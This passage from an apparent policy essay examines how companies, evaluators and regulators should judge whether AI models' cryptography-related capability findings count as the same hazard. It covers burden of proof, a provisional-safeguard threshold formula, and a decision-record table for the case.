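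The government compelled Anthropic and asked the other company. That difference alone doesn't show unfairness, because the public facts fit several explanations. Anthropic's models were already available, and officials may need more force to withdraw a model than to limit a release that hasn't happened. The models may also have differed in ability or safeguards. Or they may have been much the same, and the government may have been harder on Anthropic.

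To judge whether the government treated similar cases the same way, an outsider would need the capability findings, test conditions, safeguards and planned access for both companies' models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. An outsider would also need to know what changed between 12 June and 1 July. If Anthropic added safeguards, that may explain why the models were allowed to return. If neither the models nor their safeguards changed, the government should explain either why it withdrew the models or why it let them back.

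### Choosing who decides

The company is the natural choice to decide first because it knows its model best and can act the same day. But it shouldn't make the final decision, because it may gain from narrowly interpreting a threshold it wrote.

An independent evaluator has less at stake than the company, and METR questioned Anthropic's August conclusion about accelerated research. But an evaluator usually depends on the company for access, and the company can redact the evidence, as Anthropic did. A regulator can have the power to demand evidence from several companies, so it is best placed to compare their secret findings. But it may have interests of its own, as the NSA does, or give no reasons for its decisions.

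A sensible arrangement would divide the work much as a patent court does. The company would settle what its threshold means before testing and make the first decision on whether two findings count as the same hazard. An independent evaluator with full access would review the difficult comparisons, and a regulator with no intelligence role would hear appeals.

The company should bear the burden of proof whenever it wants to avoid safeguards or end a review. It should have to show that a doubtful finding falls outside a threshold, that an old report covers a new finding, or that a new model is no more dangerous than the reference. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Medtronic* supports this, since the company knows most about its threshold and its model. When a government keeps the evidence secret, the burden should shift to the government.

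While the evidence is incomplete, the company can apply the existing safeguards as if the new finding were the same hazard. Let q be the probability that it is, L the loss from leaving a real match unprotected, and c the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Applying them is worthwhile if

q × L > (1 − q) × c

which is the same as q > c ÷ (c + L). If the possible loss is 20 times the cost, a probability above 1 in 21, or about 5%, is enough.

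This provisional match should only add protection, and it should never excuse the company from analysing the new finding. It also needs an expiry date, because the drawbacks of a restriction grow the longer it lasts. One of Reuters' sources said the cryptography pause at Anthropic caused a delay of nearly two months. Anyone who wants to extend a provisional restriction should have to give new reasons.

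Written reasons let others challenge a decision and help the next assessor treat a similar case the same way. If the reasons contain dangerous details, the assessor can keep those in a sealed annex and publish the rest. The company should be able to appeal a restriction, and an outside researcher should be able to challenge a decision not to impose one. New evidence should reopen either kind of decision.

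### A decision record for the cryptography case

This record, as of 7 December 2026, compares the published lattice attack with the unpublished findings. The review date is only a suggestion.

| | Published lattice attack | Unpublished findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Number of weaknesses | One new attack | Unknown |
| Target | Lattice problems of the kind behind several new standards | Some cryptography in use; algorithms unknown |
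| Who could use it | Nobody at present | Unknown; Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to |
| Equipment needed | A large quantum computer and an impractical amount of computation | Unknown |
| Possible harm | None now; less confidence in the new standards over the long term | Unknown; US agencies see no immediate and widespread threat |
| Safeguard | Systems based on varied mathematics | Moving to post-quantum standards |
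| Public evidence | Anthropic's papers and outside assessments | Statements by companies and officials |

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Are they the same hazard? | Provisionally no |
| Reasons | They have different targets, and the safeguard for the unpublished findings doesn't stop the lattice attack |
| Confidence | Moderate, because it depends on statements that outsiders can't check |
| Are the two companies' unpublished findings the same? | Unknown |
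| Who compared the findings? | Unknown |
| Burden of proof | On the companies and the NSA, which hold the evidence |
| What to do meanwhile | Continue moving to post-quantum standards, and don't apply CIRG's reassurance to the unpublished findings |
| Appeal | No public procedure known |
| Review | When someone confirms the affected algorithms or improves the lattice attack, and by 7 March 2027 at the latest |

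Some of the unknown entries would be safer to fill in than others. Naming the affected algorithms could show attackers where to look, but they would learn much less from knowing who compared the findings or whether the two companies had found the same weakness.
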